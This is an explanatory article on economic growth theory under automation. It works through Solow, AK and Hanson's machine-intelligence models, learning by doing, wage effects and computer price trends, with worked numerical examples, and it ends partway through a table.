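# Economic growth after automation: models with learning by doing, and forecasts of the next growth regime

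## Growth rates, production functions and three ways technology can improve

Growth theory is the branch of economics that studies why an economy's output rises over decades and centuries, and how fast. Its standard models describe an economy in which people do the work with the help of machines. Some economists have also modeled what would happen if machines could do nearly all the work. Robin Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001) is an early example, and several others have followed.

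Estimates of AI's effect on economic growth vary widely. In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho (2025) contrast Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will add less than 2% to US output over ten years with arguments that world output could grow by more than 30% a year. In models where machines can replace people altogether, growth depends heavily on how easily they can do so, and on whether technology improves at a fixed pace or at one that depends on what the economy produces.

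### Growth rates and doubling times

World product, the total output of the world economy in a year, grew by 3.5% in 2025. In October 2026 the International Monetary Fund expected 3.1% for 2026 and 3.4% for 2027, according to The Korea Times' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026). Percentages like these are hard to compare by eye, so much of the literature converts them into a doubling time, the time output takes to double:

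$$T = \frac{\ln 2}{g} \approx \frac{0.693}{g}$$

Here $g$ is the continuous growth rate, the rate at which output is growing at each instant. At 3.1% a year, output doubles in a little over 22 years. Hanson compares an economy growing at 4.3%, which doubles in 16 years, with one growing at 45%, which doubles in about 18 months.

The difference between a continuous growth rate and a year-on-year rate is small at 4.3% but large at 45%. An economy growing continuously at 45% is 57% larger after a year, because the growth compounds within the year. Treating the 45% as a year-on-year rate would give a doubling time of 22 months instead of 18.

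Growth is *steady* when the percentage rate stays constant, so that each doubling takes as long as the one before. A growth regime, which Hanson calls a growth mode, is a long period in which world output doubles at a roughly constant pace. Growth is *super-exponential* when the percentage rate keeps rising. In the extreme case, called hyperbolic growth, the formula gives infinite output at a finite date. Suppose the growth rate is 3% today and rises in proportion to output, so that it is 6% once output has doubled and 12% once it has doubled again. The first doubling then takes about 17 years, the second 8 and the third 4, and the formula reaches infinity after 33 years. No real economy can do that, so the model must stop being accurate before then.

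Growth is called *explosive* when it is fast, whether or not it is accelerating. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) defines it as world product growing by more than 30% a year, about ten times the recent rate. At 30%, output doubles every 2.6 years. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) tightens the definition by requiring world product in a year to exceed 130% of its highest level in any earlier year, which excludes a quick rebound from a disaster. Steady growth at 45% a year is therefore explosive but not super-exponential. Growth can also accelerate without being explosive, even too slowly for anyone alive to notice. In the historical estimates that Davidson uses, it first passed 0.03% a year around 5000 BCE and 0.3% around 1400.

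### Production functions

A production function is a formula that gives output from the amounts of labour, capital and technology used. Capital means machines, buildings and other equipment that people have produced and can produce more of. The most common formula is the Cobb-Douglas function:

$$Y = A K^{\alpha} L^{1-\alpha}$$

$Y$ is output per year, $K$ is the stock of capital, $L$ is the amount of labour and $A$ is the level of technology, which scales up the output from any given capital and labour. The exponent $\alpha$ lies between zero and one, and for capital today it is typically about a third.

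For example, if $A = 1$, an economy with 300 machines and 300 workers produces 300 units a year. Doubling only the machines raises output to 378, doubling only the workers raises it to 476, and doubling both raises it to 600.

The exponents also describe how income is divided. Under competition, a machine earns what one more machine would add to output, which in this example is a third of a unit. The 300 machines together earn 100, and the workers earn the other 200. An input's exponent is therefore called its product share, which here is a third for capital and two thirds for labour. The exponents equal the shares of income only if they add up to one. When they add up to less, as in Hanson's model, they are lower bounds on those shares.

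The sum of the exponents also determines the returns to scale, or how output changes when every input doubles. If the sum is one, returns are constant and output doubles too. The usual argument for constant returns is that one could build a second copy of the whole economy next to the first. But the copy would also need land, and nobody can produce more land. If land has a product share of 5%, the exponents of the other inputs sum to 0.95, and doubling those inputs raises output by only 93%, which means diminishing returns. Returns to scale can also be increasing, because a second factory needs new machines and workers but can use the same design. If designs improve as the economy grows, doubling the machines and workers can more than double output.

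How easily one input can replace another is a separate matter, and the usual measure is the elasticity of substitution. Suppose wages rise by 10% relative to the cost of machines. If firms respond by using about 5% more machines per worker, the elasticity is 0.5, and if they use about 20% more it is 2. Below one, economists call the inputs complements; above one, substitutes. The Cobb-Douglas function has an elasticity of exactly one. The CES function (for "constant elasticity of substitution") allows any value:

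$$Y = \left[\,a K^{\rho} + (1-a) L^{\rho}\,\right]^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\varepsilon - 1}{\varepsilon}$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the elasticity and $a$ is a weight. The differences are small while machines and workers stay roughly in balance, and enormous once machines become plentiful. Start with 100 workers, 100 machines and equal weights, so that output is 100 whatever the elasticity. Then multiply the machines by a hundred and leave the workforce alone:

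| Elasticity of substitution | Output with 10,000 machines | Workers' share of income |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (complements) | 198 | 99% |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 1,000 | 50% |
| 2 (substitutes) | 3,025 | 9% |
| Infinite (perfect substitutes) | 5,050 | 1% |

In the first row no number of machines, however large, would lift output above 200.

The evidence puts present economies in the top half of the table. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a survey of the field, take the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour today to be no higher than one. Today's elasticity may be a poor guide to how far later machines will substitute for labour. In the model of *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), capital and labour can be complements at any given level of automation, but machines become able to do more of the tasks as data and capital accumulate, which eventually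 leads to runaway growth in output.

### Why capital alone stalls

An economy can save part of its output and turn it into more machines, which produce more output, part of which becomes more machines again. It is natural to expect this loop to sustain growth by itself. The standard demonstration that it does not comes from Solow, in *A Contribution to the Theory of Economic Growth* (1956). In the Solow model people save a constant fraction $s$ of output, and the capital stock grows by the amount saved:

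$$\dot K = sY$$

The dot means "change per year". Dividing by $K$ shows that capital grows at the rate $sY/K$, so for a given $s$, its growth rate depends on how much output each unit of capital yields.

Suppose the workforce and technology are fixed, people save 20% of their income, capital's share of income is a third, and the capital stock starts at three years' worth of output. Capital initially grows at 6.7% a year and output at a third of that, 2.2%. To double output, capital must rise eightfold, since the cube root of eight is two. By then each machine yields only a quarter as much as before, and capital is growing at 1.7%. The first doubling of output takes 68 years, the second 270 and the third 1,080. If machines also wear out, replacing them eventually absorbs everything people save, and growth stops. Davidson explains the slowdown intuitively: workers are eventually fully occupied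 with the machines they already have.

Saving more does not help for long. As Solow (1987), in *Growth Theory and After*, the Nobel lecture, summed up the result, a higher saving rate gives a higher level of output and faster growth for a while, but no permanent gain in the growth rate. In the Cobb-Douglas case, long-run growth comes from two things that the model takes from outside, the growth rate of the labour force, $n$, and the growth rate of technology, $g_A$:

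$$g_Y = n + \frac{g_A}{1-\alpha}$$

With a labour force growing at 1% and technology at 1.4%, output grows at 3.1%, about the world's current rate. (The 1956 paper gives the second term for output as $\alpha g_A/(1-\alpha)$, which must be a slip, because with a constant saving rate output and capital must eventually grow at the same pace.) Technology's contribution is divided by $1-\alpha$ because better technology raises output, which raises saving, which adds capital. Capital therefore amplifies progress in this model, but only weakly, since a capital share of a third multiplies technology's contribution by one and a half.

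### When machines replace workers

Solow's 1956 paper already contained an exception, a worked example using a function with an elasticity of substitution of 2, under which machines can produce something without any workers. If machines working alone can multiply faster than the labour force grows, capital and output per worker rise without limit, even without technical progress.

Perfect substitution makes the reason plain. Trammell and Korinek write it as

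$$Y = AK + BL$$

where $B$ is the output of a worker and $A$ is, roughly, how many machines a machine can build in a year. As machines accumulate, the workers' term becomes negligible and output is simply $AK$, which gives this case its name, the AK model. Capital then grows at the rate $sA$, and that rate never falls, because each new machine arrives with its own labour, so to speak, and does not wait for a free pair of hands. With the same figures as before (a saving rate of 20% and machines that each yield a third of their own value per year) output grows at 6.7% forever and doubles every ten years or so. The doublings that took 68, 270 and 1,080 years now take ten each.

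None of this guarantees fast growth. If 5% of machines wear out each year, the 6.7% growth rate falls to 1.7%, slower than the present world economy. The growth rate depends on how cheaply machines can do people's work. Erdil and Besiroglu modeled a case in which investment produces both ordinary capital and AI workers, and technology does not improve. With a saving rate of 20%, growth in their model exceeds 30% a year if an AI system that can do one person's work costs less than about 15,000 dollars.

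If production also requires a scarce resource such as land, the economy again needs technical progress to keep growing. Machines and machine labour together take the role of capital in Solow's model, and land takes the role of the workforce. Trammell and Korinek show that the growth rate is again $g_A/(1-\alpha)$, except that $\alpha$ is now the share of everything people can manufacture. If land's share is 5%, then $\alpha$ is 95%, and capital amplifies each 1% of technical progress into 20% growth, compared with 1.5% before.

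The change can also happen without a breakthrough in machines. Trammell and Korinek point out that if machines able to do all work can be built at some price, however high, wages that keep rising will eventually make them worth buying.

### Three equations for technical progress

So far the growth rate of technology has been a number supplied by hand. The oldest way of handling it is to leave it that way. With **exogenous progress**, technology improves at a rate fixed from outside the model, whatever the economy does:

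$$\frac{\dot A}{A} = g$$

Solow used this form in 1956. Kenneth Arrow disliked it, and in a 1962 paper he called projecting a trend this way "basically a confession of ignorance" (quoted by Geanakoplos in *Arrow's "Learning by Doing" and Complexity Economics*). Arrow proposed instead that people get better at producing things by producing them. He was motivated partly by the Horndal ironworks in Sweden, where output per hour rose by nearly 2% a year for fifteen years without any new investment, and partly by the aeronautical engineer T. P. Wright's finding that the labour needed for each airframe fell by about a fifth with every doubling of the number already built.

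With **learning by doing**, technology is a power of accumulated experience $X$:

$$A = c\,X^{\varphi}, \qquad \text{so that} \qquad \frac{\dot A}{A} = \varphi\,\frac{\dot X}{X}$$

Arrow measured experience by cumulative investment, while Hanson uses cumulative output. The exponent $\varphi$ measures how strongly technology responds to experience. If $\varphi$ is one third, an eightfold increase in experience doubles the level of technology.

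Even with learning by doing, growth in output per person can depend on a growing labour force. *Perspectives on learning by doing and learning by investing* (Groth, 2016) works through Arrow's case, in which the exponent is below one. If the exponent is one third and the labour force grows at 1% a year, output per person grows at 0.5% a year. If the labour force stops growing, output per person also stops growing in the long run. With an exponent of exactly one, which the economist Paul Romer later used, growth can continue with a constant workforce. With an exponent above one, output becomes infinite in finite time.

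**Deliberate research** is the third possibility. Here progress depends on the effort $R$ that goes into research, and on how much people have already discovered:

$$\frac{\dot A}{A} = \delta\,R^{\lambda} A^{-\beta}$$

The constant $\delta$ only sets the scale. The exponent $\lambda$ measures how strongly progress responds to research effort, and a positive $\beta$ means that ideas get harder to find as technology advances, so steady progress requires research effort that keeps growing. If $R$ grows at the rate $g_R$, technology settles at a growth rate of $(\lambda/\beta)\,g_R$. Erdil and Besiroglu cite an estimate of about 0.32 for that ratio in the US economy. AI can enter this equation directly, as it does in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), where AI systems do the research and it improves their own efficiency. Growth then becomes hyperbolic if $\lambda$ is larger than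 $\beta$.

The three equations can fit a history of steady growth equally well, so nobody could tell them apart from that history alone. Suppose output has grown at 3% a year for a long time and technology at 1%. The exogenous equation fits with $g$ set to 1%. Learning by doing fits with an exponent of one third, because cumulative output also grows at 3% when output growth is steady. The research equation fits if research effort has also grown at 3% and the ratio $\lambda/\beta$ is a third, which is close to the US estimate.

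If output and research effort grow at 30% a year, technology still improves at 1% a year under the first equation. Under the other two, its growth rate climbs towards 10%, which would push output growth up further.

A constant rate of progress describes the past, but it does not follow that progress will continue at that rate. Davidson looked at papers that project world product to 2100 and found that most of them treat technology as exogenous, typically improving at a constant rate. This assumption has some support, since output per person in the leading economies has grown at about 2% a year for 150 years. But throughout that period people supplied the labour, and their numbers grew slowly. As long as that remains true, output, experience and research effort cannot grow much faster than they have before, so a forecaster who picks the wrong equation may never discover the error.

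Models of automation are used to study what changes when the labour input can be manufactured. Output may then grow many times faster than it ever has. The three equations give similar results for past growth but very different results for this case.

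## Hanson's model of machine labour with constant rates of progress

Hanson's paper is usually dated 2001, but Hanson announced a first draft to an internet mailing list in September 1998 (*Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence*, 1998), and Hanson's own page, *The Economics of Science Fiction*, dates the paper to October 1998. A reader on the list asked whether a model in which the economy determines the pace of progress would fit better. In *Re: Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence* (1998), Hanson replied that economists disagree about how to build such models, and that they produce large changes in growth so easily that readers might suspect the result was rigged. In the main model, technology, computer prices and population therefore all change at constant rates set from outside the model.

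### When firms start building machine workers

Hanson uses a Cobb-Douglas production function with three inputs:

$$Y = A\,L^{\alpha} K^{\beta} M^{\gamma}, \qquad L = H + U$$

$M$ is ordinary computers, which make workers more productive but cannot replace them. $K$ is all other capital, including education and training. Labour $L$ is the sum of human labour $H$ and machine labour $U$, so a machine worker is a perfect substitute for a person. The exponent $\alpha$ is now the product share of labour, not of capital. The three exponents add up to less than one, which gives diminishing returns.

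People either consume output or turn it into capital:

$$Y = C + \dot K + P\,(\dot M + \dot U)$$

One unit of ordinary capital costs one unit of output. One unit of computing costs $P$, whether it is used as an ordinary computer or as a machine worker, and $P$ falls at a constant rate. The model gives computers their own term only because their price has fallen much faster than other prices.

Suppose investors want a return of $r$ a year. Ordinary capital then has to earn $r$ per unit. A computer has to earn more, because its owner also loses money as newer computers get cheaper. If $g_P$ is the growth rate of the computer price (a negative number), the yearly earnings that make a computer worth buying are

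$$(r - g_P)\,P$$

Suppose the interest rate is 6% and the price of computers halves every two years, a continuous fall of about 35% a year. A computer that costs 100,000 dollars must then earn about 41,000 dollars a year, mostly to cover its loss in value.

The same calculation determines when machines start doing people's jobs. Under competition, the human wage is $\alpha Y/H$, which is what one more worker adds to output. As long as the wage is below $(r - g_P)P$, nobody builds machine workers and $U$ is zero. Once the wage reaches that level, investors build enough machine workers to keep the machines' earnings equal to those of ordinary computers. Hanson's model has no date of invention, and a machine that can do everything a person does may exist long before anyone wants to buy one.

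The price of computers does not even have to fall, because, as noted earlier, rising wages eventually make machine workers worth buying at any fixed price. In the 2025 revision of their survey, Trammell and Korinek work through a model in which a machine worker always costs the same amount, $p$, while general technology improves and capital accumulates. Firms start building machine workers when

$$\frac{K}{L} > p \times \frac{\text{capital's share}}{\text{labour's share}}$$

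With a capital share of a third, firms start buying machine workers when capital per worker exceeds half the price of a machine worker. If a machine worker costs a million dollars, and capital per worker is 100,000 dollars and grows at 2% a year, this takes about 80 years.

### Growth before and after

For growth to be steady, every input has to grow at a constant rate. Ordinary capital has to keep earning $r$, so it grows at the same rate as output, $g_Y$. Computing earns less per unit every year as its price falls, so people buy more of it and it grows faster than output, at $g_Y - g_P$. Before machine workers appear, labour grows with the human population, at $g_H$. Adding up the contributions gives

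$$g_Y = g_A + \alpha g_H + \beta g_Y + \gamma\,(g_Y - g_P)$$

After the change, people are a vanishing part of the workforce, and labour grows like any other computing, at $g_Y - g_P$ instead of $g_H$. Solving for $g_Y$ gives one formula for both periods:

$$g_Y = \frac{g_A + \tilde\alpha\, g_H - \tilde\gamma\, g_P}{1 - \beta - \tilde\gamma}$$

Before automation, $\tilde\alpha = \alpha$ and $\tilde\gamma = \gamma$. Afterwards, $\tilde\alpha = 0$ and $\tilde\gamma = \alpha + \gamma$. Labour's work is as important to production as before, but computers now do it, so its share $\alpha$ is added to theirs.

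Hanson's example has product shares of 0.25 for labour, 0.5 for ordinary capital and 0.02 for computers. (Half is more than the usual third for capital because it includes education.) Population grows at 1.5% a year, technology improves at 1%, and computer prices halve every two years. Before automation:

$$g_Y = \frac{0.01 + 0.25 \times 0.015 + 0.02 \times 0.347}{1 - 0.5 - 0.02} = \frac{0.0207}{0.48} = 4.3\%$$

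Afterwards:

$$g_Y = \frac{0.01 + 0.27 \times 0.347}{1 - 0.5 - 0.27} = \frac{0.1036}{0.23} = 45\%$$

Output used to double every 16 years and now doubles every 18 months.

### Where the tenfold jump comes from

Labour became something people can manufacture and, at the same time, joined the one category of goods whose price halves every two years. The formula's numerator rose fivefold, mostly because of the falling price, and its denominator halved because labour now accumulates along with output.

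Changing one at a time separates the effects of fast computer progress and reproducible labour. If firms can build machine workers at a price that never falls, while ordinary computers keep getting cheaper as before, growth rises from 4.3% to only 7.4%, and output doubles every nine years. If nobody can build machine workers, but human workers somehow become more efficient as fast as computers get cheaper, growth rises to 22%. In Hanson's example, then, fast computer progress multiplies growth by five or six, and making labour reproducible multiplies it by about two.

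The three product shares sum to 0.77, and this split depends heavily on the missing 0.23, which Hanson never discusses on its own. It acts as the share of something nobody can produce more of, such as land, and it is also the denominator after automation. Hanson wanted a conservative estimate and so assumed strongly diminishing returns. Raising all three shares by 20% cuts the missing share from 0.23 to 0.076. When Hanson does this, and lowers the growth of technology so that growth before automation stays the same, the doubling time after automation drops below six months. The recomputed figure is 5.5 months, or continuous growth of 152% a year.

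Trammell and Korinek put the share of natural resources below 5% and see no clear sign that it is rising. The right-hand column of this table scales up Hanson's shares to match, and again lowers the growth of technology to keep growth before automation at 4.3%.

| | Fixed share 23% (Hanson) | Fixed share 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 4.3% | 4.3% |
| Human workers only, improving as fast as computers | 22% | 34% |
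| Machine workers at a constant price | 7.4% | 22% |
| Machine workers at a falling price | 45% | 235% |

When the fixed share is small, manufacturing labour is enough by itself to multiply growth by five. The formula becomes extremely sensitive when the denominator is close to zero, so the bottom-right figure, a doubling time of three and a half months, is better not read as a forecast.

If all computer prices stay constant after automation, all reproducible inputs grow at the same rate as output. Hanson's formula then reduces to Trammell and Korinek's result for an economy with land, where growth equals the rate of technical progress divided by the fixed share. With 1% technical progress, a fixed share of 5% gives 20% growth, but Hanson's share of 23% gives only 4.3%.

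The result holds only if the elasticity of substitution between land and machines is exactly one. If land is a complement, its share of income rises towards 100% and land eventually stops growth. Trammell and Korinek think a hard limit of this kind is unlikely to matter in the foreseeable future, partly because humanity uses energy at less than one five-thousandth of the rate at which sunlight delivers it to the Earth's surface. That leaves a lot of room at today's growth rates, but an economy growing at 45% a year, with energy use proportional to output, would increase its energy use five-thousandfold in 19 years. The argument is therefore weaker for the fast-growing economy, unless energy use per unit of output falls a lot.

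### Automating one job after another

In the simple model every job becomes automatable at the same moment. Hanson's second version has a continuum of jobs, numbered from 0 to 1, and people have a greater advantage over computers in some than in others:

$$\ln Y = \ln A + \beta \ln K + \rho \int_0^1 \ln f(\theta)\, d\theta, \qquad f(\theta) = a(\theta)\,h(\theta) + m(\theta)$$

Here $h(\theta)$ and $m(\theta)$ are the amounts of human and computer labour in job $\theta$, and $a(\theta)$ is the number of computers it takes to replace one person in that job. Hanson orders the jobs so that $a(\theta)$ rises with $\theta$. People and computers are substitutes within a job but complements across jobs, in the everyday sense that doing one job better makes all the others more valuable. (The elasticity of substitution between jobs is exactly one.) Hanson uses this distinction to reconcile two centuries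 in which machines mostly raised wages with a future in which machines lower them.

Firms give each job to a person or a computer, whichever is cheaper. At any time, computers do all the jobs below a border, $b$, and people do all the jobs above it. A job at the border costs the same whether a person or a computer does it, so the human wage there is $a(b)$ times what a computer earns. As computers get cheaper, the border moves up, and the product shares of human and computer labour, $\rho(1-b)$ and $\rho b$, change gradually.

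The growth formula keeps its form, with one addition to the numerator, $\rho\,\dot b$. Growth is faster while the border is moving. (Hanson's published equation has another extra term, which slows growth as $a(b)$ rises. It cancels out in a re-derivation, so it must be a slip.)

In Hanson's example of the transition, computers go from doing 25% of jobs to doing 75%. People's advantage over computers is three times as large in the 75th-percentile job as in the 25th, so human labour has to become three times as expensive relative to computing before computers take over that many jobs. Meanwhile, people are left with a third as many jobs, which cuts their wage relative to output per person to a third of its earlier level. Output per person divided by the computer price therefore has to rise ninefold. Over four years, computer prices that halve every two years fall by a factor of four, so output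 per person has to grow by a factor of 2.25, which is 22% a year.

The 22% is Hanson's assumption, but it is consistent with the rest of the model. Halfway through such a transition, the corrected formula gives total growth of 25% a year, of which 9 points come from the moving border. The conclusion does not depend much on the assumption. If output per person grew at only 2.8% a year, as in Hanson's economy before automation, the same change would take just under six years. The transition is short because of the fall in computer prices and the assumption that people's advantage varies only threefold across the middle half of jobs. If it varied a hundredfold, the transition would take 15 years at the same 2.8% growth.

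A third version separates hardware from software, and people's raw labour from their education. Software takes over the role of education and hardware the role of raw labour, so the shares move in the same way and the results still hold.

### Wages

Before automation, wages in the simple model grow at the rate of output per person, 2.8% a year. Suppose a machine worker costs a hundred times as much per year as a human one. If computer prices halve every two years, the gap closes in about 12 years, during which wages rise by 41%. From then on, if the interest rate stays the same, the wage equals the yearly cost of a machine and halves every two years, so the 41% gain is lost in one year. If computer prices did not fall, wages would grow at about 1.4% a year and the same gap would take more than three centuries to close.

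Nothing in the model stops wages from falling, and Hanson points out that they could drop below what a person needs to live on if machines can subsist on less. The number of machine workers grows at 80% a year, much faster than output, so output per worker, human or machine, keeps shrinking. Hanson compares this to Malthus's theory, in which population growth uses up every gain in production. Here, though, people can also own machines. If they keep a constant fraction of all capital, their income per person grows by more than 40% a year while their wages approach zero. The model does not specify who would own the capital.

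Customers may also want some services only from people. Hanson mentions the status of having a human servant, and Trammell and Korinek list childcare, sports, religious services and human oversight of AI. If such jobs keep a product share of 5%, output after automation grows 31% a year and doubles in 27 months instead of 18. Wages then rise with output again, at about 30% a year. But they start from a lower level, because people's share has dropped from 25% to 5%, and they need around five years to make up for the drop. The result also requires people to keep spending a constant fraction of a rapidly growing income on one another.

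How far wages fall depends on details of the model that barely affect growth. An earlier version of Trammell and Korinek's survey compares two simplified forms of Hanson's model, and growth speeds up in both. Wages fall to zero if progress improves all capital, including machine workers, but stay constant if it improves only the equipment that workers use.

The assumption of perfect substitution matters even more. In the 2025 revision, Trammell and Korinek show that if machines are very good but imperfect substitutes for people, and progress improves only the machines, wages rise as long as the CES substitution parameter $\rho$ is below the share of reproducible inputs. If fixed inputs have a share of 5%, wages rise at any elasticity of substitution below 20. With Hanson's 23%, the limit is a little above 4. Present estimates, as noted earlier, are no higher than one, but the elasticity between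 people and machines that can do every job could be far higher.

Later models have mostly kept the rise and fall in wages but changed the long-run outcome. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, also let machines take over tasks in order of difficulty, measured by how much computation each one needs. Their tasks are stronger complements than Hanson's jobs, with an elasticity of substitution below one. Wages collapse if human tasks have a maximum difficulty, because automation eventually reaches it, but they can rise forever if there is always a thick enough tail of harder tasks. Hanson's model also allows both outcomes, since human wages can keep rising if $a(\theta)$ grows without limit towards the last jobs.

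Korinek and Suh add that wages can collapse before full automation. If the range of tasks that machines can do grows faster than investors can build machines, there is too little capital to fill the newly automatable tasks, and people compete with machines for them. In one of their simulations, a burst of automation makes wages collapse in this way, and they recover once capital has caught up. Hanson's model cannot produce this sequence because its capital stock always keeps pace with automation.

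Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, reaches the same rule for wages as Hanson: people earn what it would cost to replace them with computing. Labour's share of income also goes to zero. But in Restrepo's model wages level off, on average above where they were before. The model has no fixed factor, so each additional unit of computing always adds the same amount to output, and the computing needed to replace a person eventually stops falling. In Hanson's model each additional unit of computing adds less and less. The two models therefore predict different wages because they differ on the future value of computing, not because of their assumptions about people.

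### How much depends on the constants

The interest rate is constant only within each growth regime. If people discount the future at 2% a year and have the logarithmic preferences that Hanson gives as an example, the interest rate is 2% plus the growth rate, or about 6% before automation and 47% after. It has to rise by roughly that much. If it stayed at 6%, the economy would hold ordinary capital worth eight years of output, and expanding that capital by 45% a year would take more than three times total output. At 47%, the economy holds about one year's worth, and investment takes up three quarters of output. If savers were less patient and demanded 92%, investment would take up two fifths of output and growth would still settle at 45%, because in this model, as in Solow's, saving affects the level of output but not its long-run growth rate.

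The calculations omit the transition from one interest rate to the other, which would slow the process. Capital becomes scarcer relative to output during the transition. A machine worker also has to earn about twice as much per dollar of its price, which delays the fall in wages by about two years.

Leaving out depreciation matters less. If machines wear out at a constant rate, each one has to earn that much more of its price per year, but the growth rates in the formula stay the same. A machine that lasts six years would have to earn about 58% of its price each year instead of 41%, which delays the first machine workers by eleven months. In the AK model, by contrast, depreciation lowers growth directly, because capital accumulation is the only source of growth.

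Instant production is a much stronger assumption. When it fails, rents can rise above the level given by Hanson's rule, as recent prices for AI chips show. *Chip performance per dollar*, by the research group Epoch AI, puts the 2025 price of an H100, an AI chip made by Nvidia, at 26,000 dollars. Under Hanson's rule it should rent for about 1.20 dollars an hour if it never sits idle. It rented for more than twice that in October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). Electricity, servers and idle time account for some of the difference. But rents have also been rising, which they should not do if suppliers can meet any demand at once. The rent of the newer Blackwell chips rose from 2.75 to 4.08 dollars an hour in two months in early 2026, according to The Decoder's *The AI industry is running out of compute*. By October the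 rent of another Nvidia chip, the H200, had risen 160% since January, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*.

Computing on its own can grow very fast. The stock of computing grows 2.2-fold a year in Hanson's automated economy, and Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, shows the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter growing 2.5-fold a year. But those chips are a small part of the world economy. In the model, factories, roads and power stations also double every 18 months, whereas a single gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build.

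The result depends most on how fast computer prices fall. Each percentage point of annual decline adds 1.17 points to growth after automation (0.27/0.23). If prices fell by 10% a year, growth would be 16%. If they stopped falling, growth would be 4.3%, the same as before automation in Hanson's example, so full automation would only make up for the end of progress in computers.

So far the price of computing has fallen about as fast as Hanson assumed, or a little faster. Epoch AI finds that the average dollar spent on AI chips bought 49% more performance each year from 2023 to 2025, after inflation. This is a doubling every 1.7 years, and in Hanson's formula it gives economic growth of 51% a year instead of 45%. The estimate's uncertainty range, 36% to 66% a year, gives growth of 40% to 64%. Performance per dollar changed little until mid-2024, then rose by nearly 100% a year as Blackwell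 chips took over.

Some prices have risen since the series ended in 2025. The New Indian Express' *NVIDIA GPU price rise pushes up AI infrastructure costs* reported in August 2026 that one Nvidia workstation chip cost 16,000 dollars, up from 8,565 at its launch in March 2025, amid a shortage of memory that analysts expect to last through 2027. But Hanson's $P$ is the cost of making computers, and part of the rise is probably due to scarcity, which new factories can relieve. A year or two of high prices is also weak evidence about the trend over decades.

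Chips are also only part of what a machine worker costs. Better software lets the same chip do more, and *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of reaching a given score on AI benchmarks falls five- to tenfold a year. If the price of all computer capital fell fivefold a year, growth in Hanson's formula would be about 190%. But the measured fall is for a fixed standard of performance. The best systems have needed larger models and longer reasoning, and the paper finds that this has offset the savings, sometimes more than fully. Once machines can do a given job, the price of a fixed standard becomes the relevant one, because the job only gets cheaper from then on.

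Hanson's formula requires computer prices to keep falling for as long as the fast growth lasts. In 18 years of growth at 45% a year, output doubles about twelve times and computer prices halve nine times, to about a five-hundredth of their starting level. Over that time the economy makes more than a million times as much computing as it had at the beginning, but in this version of the model that experience has no effect on how fast computers improve.

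## The same model when technology improves with production experience

As a variation on the constant-rate model, Hanson lets experience drive both kinds of progress. General technology rises with cumulative output, and computers get cheaper as experience with computers accumulates:

$$A \propto \left[\int_{-\infty}^{t} Y\,ds\right]^{\varphi}, \qquad P \propto \left[\int_{-\infty}^{t} M\,ds\right]^{-\psi}$$

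Both exponents are below one. The second integral adds up the stock of computers over time, not the number produced, but the two totals grow at the same rate on a steady path. The rest of the model is unchanged.

Hanson cites Solow's book *Learning from 'Learning by Doing'* for this way of modeling learning. Solow combined smooth learning with separate innovations that arrive at random, and had to study the result by computer simulation. In his model, early good luck could have a lasting effect on the economy. In Hanson's version all progress is smooth, which makes it possible to solve for the growth rate.

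### From experience to growth

On a steady path, cumulative output grows as fast as output itself, so technology improves at the rate

$$g_A = \varphi\, g_Y$$

Computers need one more step, because people buy more of them as they get cheaper. As in the constant-rate model, the stock of computers grows at $g_Y - g_P$, and so does experience with them. The price therefore falls at the rate

$$-g_P = \psi\,(g_Y - g_P), \qquad \text{so that} \qquad -g_P = \frac{\psi}{1-\psi}\, g_Y$$

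At this point the published paper has $-g_P = \psi\, g_Y$, which leaves out the extra purchases. It must be a slip, because the paper's final formula follows only from the corrected line. Adding up the contributions to growth gives

$$g_Y = \varphi g_Y + \tilde\alpha g_H + \beta g_Y + \tilde\gamma\left(g_Y + \frac{\psi}{1-\psi}\,g_Y\right)$$

and solving for $g_Y$ gives Hanson's result:

$$g_Y = \frac{\tilde\alpha\, g_H}{1 - \beta - \varphi - \tilde\gamma/(1-\psi)}$$

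Population growth is now the only source of growth from outside the model. Each of the three terms subtracted from 1 measures a feedback effect. If output rises by 1%, the resulting extra capital raises output by another $\beta$ percent, the extra experience by $\varphi$ percent, and the more numerous and cheaper computers by $\tilde\gamma/(1-\psi)$ percent. As long as these add up to less than 1%, each round of feedback is smaller than the one before, and growth settles at a multiple of population growth.

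Hanson chooses the exponents to reproduce the earlier example. Technology improved 1% a year while output grew 4.3%, so $\varphi$ is 0.23. Computer prices fell 35% a year while the stock of computers grew 39%, so $\psi$ is 0.89. The feedback is then 0.5 + 0.23 + 0.18, or about 0.91, and output doubles every 16 years as before.

An exponent of 0.89 means the price of computers falls by 46% each time production experience doubles, compared with 20% for Wright's airframes. The exponent is this high because the example attributes the entire fall in computer prices to learning.

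### A small shift in labour's share

If machines take over a little of people's work, labour's product share might fall from 0.25 to 0.241 and the computers' share rise from 0.02 to 0.029. With constant rates of progress, this change cuts the doubling time from 16 years to 14. Hanson reports that with learning it falls to 13 months, which matches the unrounded exponents (0.2321 and 0.8894); the rounded ones give closer to 15 months. If labour's share falls to 0.24, the feedback exceeds one and steady growth is no longer possible.

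This small shift matters because computing grows nine times as fast as output in this economy. Moving 0.009 of product share to computers therefore adds about 0.08 to the feedback, which was only 0.087 short.

The formula gives only the growth rate that the economy eventually reaches, but if the interest rate stays constant, the same equations can be solved for the path of growth over time. When the shares change, technology is still improving at its old pace, so growth starts at the same rate as in the constant-rate model. It then rises as experience accumulates faster. With labour's share at 0.241, growth starts at 5.0%, is about 9% after a century, and takes some 320 years to reach 30%. The 13-month doubling time comes later still. With the share at 0.24, growth starts at 5.1% and is about 11% after a century, and output becomes infinite after 420 years. Growth in the two economies therefore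 differs little for several generations, despite their very different long-run outcomes.

The picture changes when machines take over more of the work:

| Part of labour's share taken over by machines | Growth at constant rates of progress, and at first with learning | What follows with learning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | Steady at 4.3% |
| 3.6% (share falls to 0.241) | 5.0% | Rises towards 64% over centuries |
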